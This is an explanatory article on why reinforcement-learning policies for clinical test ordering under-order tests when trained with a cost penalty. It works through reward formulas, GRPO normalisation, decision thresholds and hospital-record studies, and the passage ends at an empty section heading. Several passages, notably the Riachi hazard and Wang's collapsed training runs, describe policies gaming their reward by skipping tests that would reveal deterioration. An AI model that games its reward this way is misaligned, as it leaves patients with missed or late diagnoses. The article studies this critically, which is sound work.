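# Under-ordering of clinical tests by policies trained with a cost penalty

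## How a learned policy comes to order medical tests

Some clinical decision-support systems, which are computer programs that advise doctors on diagnosis and treatment, recommend medical tests. Researchers have trained several of these by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many courses of action, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts towards those that scored well. The score typically rises when the program reaches the right diagnosis and falls with each test it orders. This penalty discourages unnecessary tests, but if it is too large, the program under-orders, meaning that it leaves out tests whose absence puts a patient at an unacceptable risk of a missed or late diagnosis.

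### A patient with chest pain

When a patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, the doctor at first has only the patient's age, history, vital signs and description of the pain. The cause may be acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. But a clot in the lung, a tear in the aorta or a collapsed lung can look much the same, according to *Advantage of Using of High-Sensitivity Troponin I Compared to Conventional Troponin I*.

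A patient with acute chest pain first gets an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. *How to Approach Patients with Acute Chest Pain* (Inoue and Minamino, 2024) recommends doing this within 10 minutes. Then the doctor measures troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood. *Rapid risk stratification of acute coronary syndrome* describes the European guideline for this step. A first value far below the upper limit of normal rules out a heart attack, and one far above it rules one in. If the value is in between, the doctor repeats the test after an hour. A marked change suggests a heart attack, while little change makes one less likely.

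At each step, the doctor looks at the information so far and either orders a test or stops. After each test, the doctor reads the result and repeats the process.

*Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* puts the share of these patients with acute coronary syndrome below 10%, so most of the testing finds nothing. The few positive results still matter a great deal. Most emergency clinicians consider a miss rate under 1% acceptable, but earlier studies found that they miss 2–4% of cases and that the patients they miss die at nearly twice the rate of those they admit.

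### What a test costs

The United States spends an estimated 10 to 13 billion dollars a year on evaluating acute chest pain, according to the same review of scoring systems. The evaluation can also be slow. *A single centre prospective cohort study addressing the effect of a rule-in/rule-out troponin algorithm* reports that older troponin tests needed two samples at least six hours apart, which lengthened the hospital stay and delayed treatment.

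Blood loss matters for patients who stay longer. *Patient harm associated with serial phlebotomy and blood waste* measured 33.1 mL drawn for testing and 15.0 mL discarded per patient per day in one Canadian intensive care unit, and found that blood draws were statistically associated with anemia and transfusion. *Small-Volume Blood Collection Tubes to Reduce Transfusions in Intensive Care* (2023) reports a randomised trial that switched 25 intensive care units to smaller tubes. The main analysis found no significant drop in transfusions, but a planned secondary analysis with more patients found a 12% relative drop that barely reached significance.

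Scans expose patients to radiation. *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* (2025) projects about 103,000 future cancers from the 93 million CT examinations performed in the United States in 2023, or roughly one per 900 examinations. This figure comes from a risk model and ranged from 80,000 to 127,000 under different assumptions. Tests also raise false alarms. Most of the 991 American internists in *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey* had seen an incidental finding lead to further tests and procedures that found nothing important and harmed the patient.

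A cost penalty has a legitimate purpose, but test prices are a poor guide to how large it should be. Zhi, Ding and colleagues (2013) observe in *The Landscape of Inappropriate Laboratory Testing* that laboratory testing accounts for only about 3–5% of healthcare spending. The prescriptions, scans, operations and hospital stays that follow from tests cost far more. A penalty based on the price of a blood test omits the cost of a needless operation the test may lead to, as well as the savings from a hospital stay it may prevent.

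### Policy, reward and penalty weight

A policy is the learned rule that turns the current information about a patient into the next action. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, compare it to a clinical protocol, but one that can take in more detail about the individual patient. In *CDPR* (Peng, Cai and colleagues, 2026), that information is the patient's first presentation plus every test so far with its result. The policy is a language model that then either names an examination or commits to a diagnosis. Committing to a diagnosis is called the stopping action because it ends the testing. A trajectory is one complete run on one patient, from first information to final decision.

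The reward is the number that training maximises. In its standard form it is

$$R(\tau) = V(\hat{d}, d^{*}) - \lambda \sum_{t} c(a_t)$$

where τ is the trajectory, V is the value of giving the final diagnosis when the true one is d*, and c is the cost of each test along the way. In the simplest version V is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty weight λ sets how much reward a trajectory loses per unit of test cost. With λ at 0.001 per dollar, a correct diagnosis after 200 dollars of testing scores 0.8. At λ = 0 extra tests are free, and a large enough λ makes skipping even a useful test the best-scoring choice.

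Researchers fill in the formula differently. *Effective Medical Test Suggestions Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) subtracts the same penalty for every test and adds a bonus for each symptom or abnormal result the program finds. Peng and colleagues give separate weights to the number of tests, their price in dollars and any requests for unavailable examinations. Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Effective Medical Diagnosis*, assign separate values to correctly identifying a sick patient and correctly clearing a healthy one, so the designer must decide how much more the first is worth.

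The symbol λ also changes meaning between papers. In *Cost-Sensitive Diagnosis and Learning Leveraging Public Health Data* (2019), it multiplies wrong predictions, and a higher λ leads to more testing. Dividing the whole reward by λ shows that this λ is the inverse of the penalty weight above. Yu and colleagues use λ for the value of a true positive and a different letter for the weight on cost.

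### How training changes the policy

Training runs the policy on many cases, computes the reward of each trajectory and adjusts the policy's parameters so that the actions in high-reward trajectories become more likely. With this kind of reward, nobody labels the right next test, so the probability of ordering a test changes only through the rewards of the trajectories that include it.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that Peng and colleagues build on, scores each run against other runs on the same case. It samples a group of runs (four by default in their experiments) and calculates each run's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the run's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes actions from runs with a positive advantage more likely and actions from runs with a negative advantage less likely, with a cap on how much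 any single update counts.

Suppose λ = 0.001 per dollar and the policy makes four runs on one chest-pain patient. One run reaches the right diagnosis for 100 dollars and scores 0.9, and another reaches it for 300 dollars and scores 0.7. A third stops at once with a wrong answer and scores 0, and the fourth spends 200 dollars, is still wrong, and scores −0.2. The advantages are about +1.2, +0.8, −0.8 and −1.2, so correctness matters more than cost. But if all four runs miss the diagnosis, they differ only in cost, and the cheapest wrong run gets a positive advantage. Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation, that advantage is just as large when the runs differ by a few dollars as when they differ by hundreds. The same happens when all four are right, which is fine if the extra tests were unnecessary but less so if the cheapest run was a lucky guess.

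Peng and colleagues account for cost at individual actions rather than simply subtracting it from the score of the whole run. Where the policy is uncertain which action to take next, they try the main alternatives, continue each for up to three steps and score the results by correctness minus costs. They then give the action the policy took a bonus or a deduction, depending on how it compares with the average of those alternatives. They do this because a reward for correctness alone, given once at the end, doesn't distinguish a run with a few well-chosen tests from one with many redundant tests.

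### Reaching a diagnosis and monitoring an inpatient

The chest-pain case is an example of a diagnosis task, in which a policy gathers information until it commits to an answer. One typical dataset, from Yu and colleagues, covers 43,472 patients and 39 laboratory tests grouped into 6 panels. The policy orders panels one at a time and then predicts whether the patient's ferritin, a marker of iron storage, is abnormal.

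The monitoring task concerns patients already in hospital, whose blood values doctors measure repeatedly. There is no final diagnosis to score, so the reward must be based on something else. *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units* (2018) uses a reward with four parts. One part is information gain, which rewards a test when its result differs from the forecast by more than a set margin. A result that confirms a stable value adds nothing to this part, even if the doctor wanted confirmation. Another part is a cost that depends on the time since the last measurement. It is 1 for an immediate repeat and decays exponentially after that. With the paper's decay setting of 6, it falls to 0.37 after six units of time and to 0.02 after 24.

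A diagnostic policy under-orders when it stops testing too soon, and a monitoring policy does so when it waits too long between tests and so detects a deterioration late. *An Automated Clinical Laboratory Decision Support System for Test Utilization* defines underutilization as indicated tests that doctors do not order, or do not order in time to help, which covers both cases.

### Fewer tests and too few tests

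What doctors order is a doubtful baseline for judging a policy, because doctors order many tests without a good reason and omit many that they should order. A policy that orders fewer tests than doctors do is therefore not necessarily under-ordering. Zhi and colleagues pooled 42 audits of laboratory testing and found that 20.6% of the tests doctors ordered were not indicated, while doctors failed to order 44.8% of the tests that were indicated. The second figure rests on only 18 measurements, compared with 114 for the first, and the two percentages have different denominators, so they don't establish that underuse is twice as common as overuse.

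*Laboratory Demand Management Strategies* cites reviews of malpractice claims, which found that failure to order the right test contributed to 55% of missed or delayed diagnoses in outpatient claims and 58% in emergency claims. These claims are selected for harm, so they can't be used to estimate the rate among ordinary patients.

Calling a policy's omissions under-ordering requires a standard for which tests are necessary. The most explicit candidate is a clinical guideline. Under the European troponin rule, for example, omitting the second blood draw is acceptable after a very low first value but an error after an intermediate one. Expert judgement can fill some of the gaps in guidelines. *Management of Infants with Brief Resolved Unexplained Events (BRUE)* describes a formal procedure for this, the RAND/UCLA method, in which a panel reads the evidence and rates whether a procedure's expected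 benefit exceeds its expected harm by a wide enough margin. The panel leaves financial cost out of the rating, which is useful because a standard that already included cost could hardly be used to detect that a cost penalty was too high.

Most training data come with neither a guideline check nor a panel, so researchers often fall back on what the treating doctor ordered. The obvious reward is then the overlap between the policy's orders and the patient's record, meaning the number of tests in both divided by the number in either. If the record lists eight tests and a policy solves the case with four of them, it scores 0.5, while a policy that copies all eight scores 1. *MedAction* (2026) points out that overlap rewards coverage of the record rather than tests that help the diagnosis. The record is also biased, because results are not missing at random. *Cost-optimal Sequential Testing via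 Doubly Robust Q-learning* (2026) notes that the presence of a test result carries information about the patient's risk and the doctor's earlier decisions.

One could instead ask whether a test affected the diagnosis, but the answer depends on whether one judges before or after seeing the result. More than nine in ten chest-pain patients do not have acute coronary syndrome, and for many of them the final diagnosis would be the same without the troponin test. The test was still necessary, because nobody could tell beforehand which patients had the syndrome. If applied in hindsight, this standard will undercount tests used to rule out a condition.

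These standards give different results in practice. Audits using expert review found 29.0% of orders inappropriate, compared with 16.1% for audits using fixed criteria, and Zhi and colleagues warn that different criteria may contradict each other. They favor the explanation that written criteria are incomplete and experts catch what the criteria omit, but they concede that reviewers may simply expect to find waste. Peng and colleagues add that several different sequences of tests can legitimately lead to the same diagnosis, so experts would rarely agree on a single correct next step.

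### Accuracy, cost and the frontier between them

Most papers report averages without assessing whether each test was necessary. The measures are accuracy, which is the percentage of cases in which the final diagnosis matches the recorded one, and the average number and cost of tests per patient. Peng and colleagues report all three for 952 inpatients from a partner hospital. In the selection below, CDPR-4B is their system and DiagAgent-14B is an earlier diagnostic agent that another group trained by reinforcement learning.

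| System | Accuracy (%) | Average number of tests | Average cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDPR-4B | 30.06 | 1.24 | 16.58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.40 | 2.01 | 60.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.97 | 1.17 | 67.39 |
| DiagAgent-14B | 34.24 | 5.32 | 263.17 |

GPT-5.4 ordered the fewest tests and still spent four times as much as CDPR-4B, so a low count does not imply a low bill.

The accuracy-cost frontier is the set of policies for which no other policy is both more accurate and cheaper. Among the systems in this comparison, CDPR-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4 are on the frontier. DiagAgent-14B is not, because GPT-5.4 was more accurate at about a quarter of the cost. Moving from CDPR-4B to GPT-5.4 gives about 66 more correct diagnoses among the 952 patients, at roughly 735 dollars each. Choosing λ means making a value judgement about whether that price is worth paying. GPT-5.4 ordered slightly fewer tests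 than CDPR-4B, so the number of tests can't explain its higher accuracy; it may have chosen better tests or may just be a stronger model. We also can't tell from the averages whether any of those 66 patients went without a necessary test.

A policy on the accuracy-cost frontier is not necessarily safe either. In the ferritin data of Yu and colleagues, 8.9% of patients have an abnormal value, so a rule that ordered no tests and called everyone normal would be right 91.1% of the time. Because no policy can cost less than zero, this rule would lie on the frontier even though it would miss every abnormal patient. Yu and colleagues therefore replace accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of abnormal patients that a policy finds with the share of its positive calls that are correct. The rule that orders nothing has an F1 score of zero.

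## When a cost penalty makes skipping a test the best-scoring choice

A policy that maximises a reward with a cost penalty orders a test only if the expected gain in reward from the result exceeds the penalty. For a rare disease, that gain can be tiny even when a missed case is likely to be fatal.

### The skipping rule

Suppose the policy has information h about a patient. If it stops, it gives the diagnosis with the highest expected value and scores S(h) on average. If it orders test a instead, it pays λc(a), reads the result and continues as well as it can. Let J stand for the best average score from any state of information onwards, after subtracting the cost of later tests. Stopping scores more than ordering the test when

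$$\lambda\, c(a) > \mathbb{E}\left[J(h, \text{result})\right] - S(h)$$

The right-hand side is the expected gain from the test. The best-scoring policy skips a test when the penalty exceeds this gain, and it stops testing when this holds for every remaining test.

The gain from a test includes any gain from later steps that its result makes possible, and sometimes the whole gain comes from those steps. Freund, Rousseau and colleagues (2015), in *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, describe the usual sequence for a suspected clot in the lung when the risk is not high. The doctor orders a D-dimer blood test, which rarely misses a clot but is often positive without one, and follows a positive result with a CT scan. As an illustration, suppose that 10% of patients have a clot, the blood test costs $20 and is positive in all of them and in half of the others, the scan costs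 $400 and is always right, and λ is 0.0003 per dollar. Scanning everyone gains 0.10 in accuracy but adds a penalty of 0.12. The blood test alone gains nothing, because a positive result raises the probability of a clot to only 18% and "no clot" remains the best guess. Scanning only the patients with a positive blood test still gains 0.10, and the average penalty for both tests is 0.072. A policy that valued each test only by its immediate effect on the diagnosis would order neither.

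Training methods that look a limited number of steps ahead can miss benefits that arrive later. The three-step look-ahead of Peng and colleagues, for example, ends in a forced diagnosis, so it does not count any benefit after that point.

### A rare disease and a $400 test

Suppose 2% of patients have a dangerous disease, and nothing in their history or symptoms distinguishes them. A perfect test costs $400. A correct diagnosis earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the cost penalty λ is 0.0001 per dollar.

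Calling everyone healthy without testing is right 98% of the time, so it scores 0.98. Testing everyone raises accuracy to 100%, a gain of 0.02, but the penalty of 0.0001 × 400 = 0.04 lowers the score to 0.96. The best-scoring policy therefore tests nobody, and among 10,000 patients it misses all 200 who have the disease.

Setting λ to 0.0001 makes one unit of reward worth $10,000, so the designer has valued a correct diagnosis at that amount, perhaps without noticing. Finding one case requires 50 tests, which cost $20,000 in total, so a hospital willing to pay that much to find a deadly disease should not train on this reward.

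One fix is to lower λ below 0.00005, which brings the penalty under 0.02, so the policy tests everyone. Another is to lower the score for a miss, and any score below −1 is enough. If a miss scores −49, for example, calling everyone healthy averages 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−49) = 0. Testing everyone scores 1 more than that before the penalty, so the penalty of 0.04 hardly matters. (If false alarms score 0, calling everyone sick without a test averages 0.02, so the gain over the best untested option is 0.98.)

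Under an accuracy reward, if a test is perfect and the policy would otherwise miss the disease, the rule reduces to skipping the test when the probability of disease divided by the price of the test is less than λ. Here that ratio is 0.02/400 = 0.00005, half of λ. *Pandora's Regret* (Flores, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) derives the same ratio for a different problem, in which a doctor tests for one candidate disease at a time until the right one turns up. The cheapest order starts with the highest ratio of probability to cost. That search always continues until it finds the disease, whereas a penalised policy can stop early and skip the candidates at the end of the order. The ratio does not include how dangerous a disease is, so a rare fatal condition that needs an expensive scan comes last.

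### The threshold approach

Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives a version of this rule for doctors. It derives two thresholds for a patient's probability of disease. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result can change the decision.

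Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, works through the algebra with the cost of the test included. The testing threshold is

$$P_{\text{test}} = \frac{(1-\text{specificity})\,C + T}{\text{sensitivity}\times B + (1-\text{specificity})\,C}$$

where B is the cost of leaving a sick person untreated, C is the cost of treating a healthy person and T is the cost of the test. Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. For a perfect test the threshold is simply T/B.

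The formula also applies to a trained policy if diagnosing replaces treating. T becomes λ times the price of the test, B the reward lost through a miss, and C the reward lost through a false alarm. In the example above, T/B is 0.04/1, so the testing threshold is 4% and a patient with a 2% risk falls below it. The table shows the threshold for three different miss scores, with a false alarm always scoring 0. The last column shows the threshold when the perfect test is replaced by one with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at the same price.

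| Score for a miss | Testing threshold, perfect test | Testing threshold, 90% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 14% |
| −1 | 2% | 7.4% |
| −49 | 0.08% | 0.31% |

Lowering λ does not always make the imperfect test worth ordering. If a miss scores 0, the 90% test can raise the expected score only when the patient's risk is above 10%, even if the test is free. For a patient with a 2% risk, a positive result raises the risk to about 16%, so "healthy" is still the most probable diagnosis and the test does not increase an accuracy reward. Any penalty above zero then makes skipping the test the best-scoring choice. A doctor would see a 16% risk of a deadly disease as a reason to investigate further, but learning of that risk can improve the score only if a better test is available or a miss is penalized more than a false alarm.

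A real policy also has information about each patient, so it would test those whose symptoms put their risk above the threshold and skip the rest. It would miss fewer cases than in the example, but the threshold still limits how safe the policy can be. With a 4% threshold, patients with a 3% risk go untested, although most emergency clinicians want to miss fewer than 1% of cases of acute coronary syndrome. If a miss scores 0, the designer would have to cut λ to 0.000025 to lower the threshold for the perfect $400 test to 1%.

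The threshold approach can itself recommend too little testing. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that its derivation assumes every test has a fixed sensitivity and specificity, while many tests return a number and the best cut-off depends on the patient's prior risk. Ignoring this raises the testing threshold, lowers the test-treatment threshold, or both, so fewer patients qualify for the test. By the same reasoning, a policy that receives only "positive" or "negative" from a troponin test will value it less than a policy that receives the measured concentration.

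### How a small change in λ can end all testing

One might expect the number of tests to fall gradually as λ rises. For a given type of patient it may not. Suppose a policy can order no tests, one test or two tests, with accuracies of 0.70, 0.78 and 0.90 and costs of 0, 1 and 2. The scores at several penalty weights are:

| λ | No tests | One test | Two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
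| 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The best policy orders both tests when λ is below 0.10 and neither when λ is above 0.10. It never orders exactly one, because a single test scores better than no tests only when λ is below 0.08 and better than two tests only when λ is above 0.12.

The best choice jumps from two tests to none because the second test adds more accuracy (0.12) than the first (0.08). If the first test added 0.12 and the second 0.08, one test would be best for every λ between 0.08 and 0.12, and the decline would be gradual. A policy is likely to drop tests together when they are useful mainly in combination, like the blood test and the scan for a lung clot. An average over many types of patient can hide these jumps because they occur at different values of λ for different types, so the mean number of tests may fall smoothly.

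If those three policies are the only options, the one-test policy is on the accuracy-cost frontier, since neither of the others is both cheaper and more accurate. Yet it does not maximise any weighted sum of accuracy and cost. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a policy that maximises a weighted sum is on the frontier, but some policies on the frontier do not maximise any weighted sum.

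I think this is compatible with a theorem by Yu and colleagues that seems to contradict it. They prove that every policy on their frontier of cost and F1 score maximises some weighted sum of true positives, true negatives and cost. Their proof optimises over how often a policy takes each action, so it includes policies that choose at random. Giving two tests to a random half of patients and none to the rest costs 1 on average and is right 80% of the time, compared with 78% for the one-test policy. The one-test policy is therefore not on the frontier when random policies are allowed. But a hospital might well prefer one test for everyone to leaving a random half of its patients untested. And at λ = 0.10 these random policies all score the same, whatever the split, so training on the reward doesn't favour any particular one. With a constrained objective, such as a cap on spending or on missed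 cases, the designer can specify an intermediate policy directly.

### What GRPO does to a small penalty

The skipping rule assumes that training finds the policy with the highest average reward. GRPO does not exactly maximize average reward, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Take four runs that all reach the right diagnosis at costs of $100, $200, $300 and $400. Their rewards are 1 − 100λ, 1 − 200λ and so on. Subtracting the mean removes the 1, and since the standard deviation is also proportional to λ, the division removes λ:

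$$A_i = \frac{-\lambda(c_i - \bar{c})}{\lambda\,\sigma_c} = -\frac{c_i - \bar{c}}{\sigma_c}$$

The advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether λ is 0.001 or 0.00001. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, so this breaks down when λ is almost zero.)

If the $100 run is wrong and λ is 0.0001, the rewards become −0.01, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and the advantages become −1.73, +0.60, +0.58 and +0.55. The advantages then depend mostly on correctness, and the cost differences between the three correct runs barely affect them. *SPPO* (2026) derives similar values for a reward with no cost term, where three correct runs out of four would get +0.58 each and the wrong one would get −1.73.

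Several groups have analysed this normalisation, mostly for mathematics problems and simulated environments. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) credits *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) with showing that the division gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all runs succeed or nearly all fail. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) describes the same effect with a length penalty, the closest parallel to a penalty on tests, where longer reasoning earns a language model slightly less reward. When every run on a problem is correct, training goes into shortening answers instead of solving harder problems. Kassenaar and colleagues dropped the division and only subtracted the mean. Their model's average response then fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 0.796 to 0.782.

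For rare diseases, the consequence is more serious than a distorted emphasis. This is a derivation, not a published result about medical tests. The example is again the disease that affects 2% of patients, now with two runs in each group of four ordering the perfect test and two calling the patient healthy without it. If the patient is healthy, all four runs are right, but the tested runs lose 0.04 in penalty, so after normalisation they get −1 and the untested runs get +1. If the patient is sick, only the tested runs are right, so they get +1 and the untested runs get −1. These values are equal in size and opposite in sign for the two kinds of patient, and 98% of patients are healthy, so training moves the policy away from testing.

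Changing λ does not alter this result, and neither does scoring a miss at −49, because the division shrinks that loss back to −1. In this simple setting, the policy would learn to test only if more than half of the training cases had the disease. Without the division, and with a miss scored at −49, healthy patients contribute 0.98 × 0.02 against testing and sick patients contribute 0.02 × 24.98 in favour, so testing wins, as the skipping rule requires. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) proves a related fact for groups of two runs, where normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

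In real training, runs differ in several tests at once, and if no single default diagnosis is right for most patients, more groups will contain both right and wrong answers. Peng and colleagues normalise scores that include cost terms, and their policy was still more accurate than one trained with plain GRPO. The amplification is a reason to check whether a policy has stopped ordering some tests, but it doesn't guarantee that this will happen.

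The most direct experimental evidence comes from Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, who trained language models on simulated household tasks and added a small reward for predicting what they would observe next. When all attempts in a group failed the task, this bonus was the main difference between them. Wang proves that dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the bonus's coefficient, and tested this with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. All three training runs collapsed, with final success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%, although the models predicted their observations almost perfectly. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of training without the bonus.

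Every baseline run in Wang's experiments carried a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, under the same normalisation, and none collapsed, so a small penalty can be amplified without doing damage. Wang concludes that a signal is dangerous if it keeps varying within groups and the model can improve it without doing the task, although even this combination did not always cause a collapse. The penalty for invalid actions is a poor substitute for a test cost because a model can avoid invalid actions and still complete the task, whereas the easiest way to avoid test costs is to stop testing. I suspect test costs are more like the prediction bonus, but nobody seems to have compared them.

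Dividing by the whole training batch's standard deviation instead of the group's, as *TRiMS* (2026) does, would also fix the rare-disease example, because healthy and sick patients would then share a divisor. Dropping the division can cause other problems. In the tool-use experiments of *GDPO* (2026), which combined a reward for correct answers with one for correct formatting, removing the division reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76% to 0%. A third option is to multiply the reward for a correct answer by a cost factor instead of subtracting a penalty. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) applies this method to response length and shows that the pressure to shorten responses weakens when the task reward is low. If the method were applied to tests, a wrong diagnosis would score 0 however much the tests cost, so training would no longer favour the cheapest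 run in a group of four wrong ones, though it would still favour the cheapest in a group of four correct ones.

### Wrong weights, missing harms and failed learning

A policy that leaves out necessary tests may be doing so for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

The weights may be wrong. In the $400 example, the reward includes everything relevant, both missed cases and money, but trades them at a rate few hospitals would accept. Changing λ or the score for a miss fixes this if the designer knows the right rate, but that rate is hard to establish. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) compares estimates of the probability at which doctors should treat tuberculosis when no further test is available. Calculations from the harms of the disease and its treatment give roughly 2–3%, while doctors asked for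 their own threshold say 20–50%. A designer would end up with very different rewards depending on which of these sources they used to value a missed case.

The right rate also varies between patients with the same suspected disease. De Rooij and colleagues report thresholds from a study that asked clinicians about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. The testing threshold was 8.2% for stable hospital patients and 0.08% for unstable ones, because a wrong negative diagnosis is much more dangerous for unstable patients. A policy trained with a reward that assigns the same value to every missed case of tuberculosis must over-test stable patients, under-test unstable ones, or both.

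A harm may also be missing from the reward. If the reward depends only on the final diagnosis, a correct answer that arrives after the patient has deteriorated scores the same as a prompt one, and no choice of λ changes that. The recorded diagnosis can also be wrong. If the treating doctor missed a disease because nobody ordered the test, a policy that skips the same test matches the record and is scored as correct.

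Riachi and colleagues describe a possible hazard of reward design, though they don't report a case of it. If the reward falls whenever a test result shows that the patient is getting worse, a policy can score better by not suggesting tests, such as the regular blood tests that would reveal a worsening infection. This could happen even at λ = 0, because the reward penalises the bad result instead of the underlying illness.

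They also find a subtler flaw in the reward used by *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units*, which penalises increases in an organ failure score. Laboratory tests do not directly change organ failure, and the model omits the treatments that do. Doctors test the sickest patients most often, and those patients' scores tend to stay high, so the records can make frequent testing look harmful for the patients who need it most.

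Finally, a policy may skip tests even when the reward favors testing, because it hasn't yet learned to interpret the results. Suppose a skilled policy could use a test to raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.90 at a penalty of 0.05. Early in training, the policy misinterprets most results and gains only 0.02 in accuracy. Testing then lowers its score by 0.03, so training makes the test less likely, and the policy sees fewer results from which to learn. It can end up ordering no tests and scoring 0.70, although it could have scored 0.85 by learning to use the test.

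Kassenaar and colleagues report a similar problem in their work on reasoning length. Their model chooses among three modes of reasoning, and a mode with even a small advantage is sampled and reinforced more often and soon displaces the others. They prevented this by forcing the model to try every mode at the start of training and correcting the advantages when one mode became too common. In an earlier attempt on a number puzzle of uniform difficulty, the model collapsed to a single mode because longer reasoning did not improve accuracy. Wang's collapsed models did not recover after any of the later changes Wang tried, including changes to the coefficient, which suggests that waiting to intervene is unwise.

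Yu and colleagues' training method happens to protect against part of this problem. Each training episode begins with a random subset of the patient's results already visible, and a separate classifier learns to diagnose from whatever is available. The classifier therefore trains on test results even while the part that chooses tests orders few of them.

Comparing the learned policy with a full-testing baseline can separate failed learning from a faulty reward. The baseline pairs a diagnostic model trained on complete results with a fixed rule that orders every test, and is scored on average training reward, including the penalty. If the baseline scores higher, the learned policy has failed to maximise its own reward, and changing the reward's weights is not the first thing to try. If the learned policy scores higher, it may still not be optimal, but the reward becomes the most likely cause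 of the under-ordering. Determining whether the reward has the wrong weights or leaves out some harms then requires looking at outcomes it doesn't contain.

### Skipping a test can be the right decision

If the reward's weights are sensible, I think a penalty on tests is basically ordinary cost-effectiveness reasoning. Doctors and health systems already decline to order tests with too little benefit, and writing the trade-off down as a number at least lets people criticize it.

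For a suspected lung clot, Freund and colleagues cite a calculation by Pauker and Kassirer's method that patients with a risk below 1.8% should not have a D-dimer test, since a positive result would require a CT scan whose harms outweigh its benefits. Doctors apply this threshold through the PERC rule, which identifies low-risk patients by eight criteria, including age under 50 and normal oxygen levels. Freund and colleagues also quote an estimate that testing 10,000 patients who meet all eight would find 30 clots that doctors would otherwise miss, but might cause 73 serious adverse events, 36 of them fatal. The range for deaths is wide, from 4 to 69, so the estimate is better evidence for caution about testing than for a precise ratio of harms to benefits.

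That calculation weighs harm to patients against benefit to patients. A λ expressed in dollars does this only if it includes the harms of a scan as well as its price. Applying the 1.8% threshold also requires knowing the patients' risk. In the original American study, 1.4% of patients who met all eight criteria had a clot, while two European studies found 5.4% and 6.7%. Freund and colleagues attribute part of the gap to weaknesses in the European studies, such as including patients who weren't low-risk to begin with. A policy trained on the American patients would have learned to skip the test, and would have kept skipping it for patients whose risk was well above the threshold.

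Sound cost-effectiveness reasoning can also lead to more testing for some patients. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) used a predictive model of heart attack risk to examine doctors' testing decisions. Doctors tested many patients who were predictably at low risk and did not benefit, and they failed to test many who were predictably at high risk. A policy with accurate risk estimates and a well-set penalty would order fewer tests for the low-risk patients and more for the high-risk ones.

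## Studies on hospital records: laboratory tests in intensive care and diagnosis

Test-ordering policies are easiest to train on hospital records, which already contain thousands of patients' results and put nobody at risk. Three studies of such policies between 2018 and 2025 report fewer or cheaper tests with little loss on their own measures of quality. It is less clear whether those measures would detect under-ordering.

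### Four blood tests in intensive care

*An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units*, by Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt, is about the monitoring task in intensive care. The data come from MIMIC-III, a public database of more than 58,000 admissions to a Boston hospital. The authors selected 6,060 adults who stayed between one and twenty days and had at least one value for each of 20 common measurements. They set aside 2,424 of them for evaluation.

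Every hour, the policy decides whether to order each of four blood tests. White cell count and lactate help doctors recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Creatinine and blood urea nitrogen are waste products that build up when the kidneys fail. Doctors typically measured these only two or three times a day, so a statistical model forecasts the values for the hours in between.

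The reward has four parts. The first adds 1 for testing when the patient's predicted organ failure score, which runs from 0 to 24, has risen by at least 2 points in the last hour. Riachi and colleagues criticised this reward for penalising such rises, but the published formula rewards a test when one occurs. The second part adds 1 for each type of treatment, such as antibiotics or dialysis, that starts in the hour after a test. The authors reason that a test followed at once by treatment probably gave the doctor useful information. But this part undervalues tests that rule a condition out, because it adds nothing when a normal result lets a doctor withhold antibiotics.

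The third part pays for information. In the formula, it compares the forecast with the last measured value and pays for any difference above a margin, which the authors set at the median forecast error. The fourth part is the cost of each test:

$$\text{cost} = e^{-\Delta/6}$$

Here Δ is the time since the last measurement of the same test. If Δ is in hours, as the hourly decisions suggest, the penalty totals 1.47 a day for testing every six hours, 0.27 for every twelve hours, and 0.02 for once a day. Halving the testing frequency would halve a flat penalty, but under this formula, going from every six hours to every twelve cuts the penalty by 82%. A policy gains almost nothing by testing less than daily. The penalty therefore discourages rapid repeats much more than it discourages daily testing. The formula is the same for all four tests, so it doesn't account for their prices.

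### Matching the number of tests that doctors order

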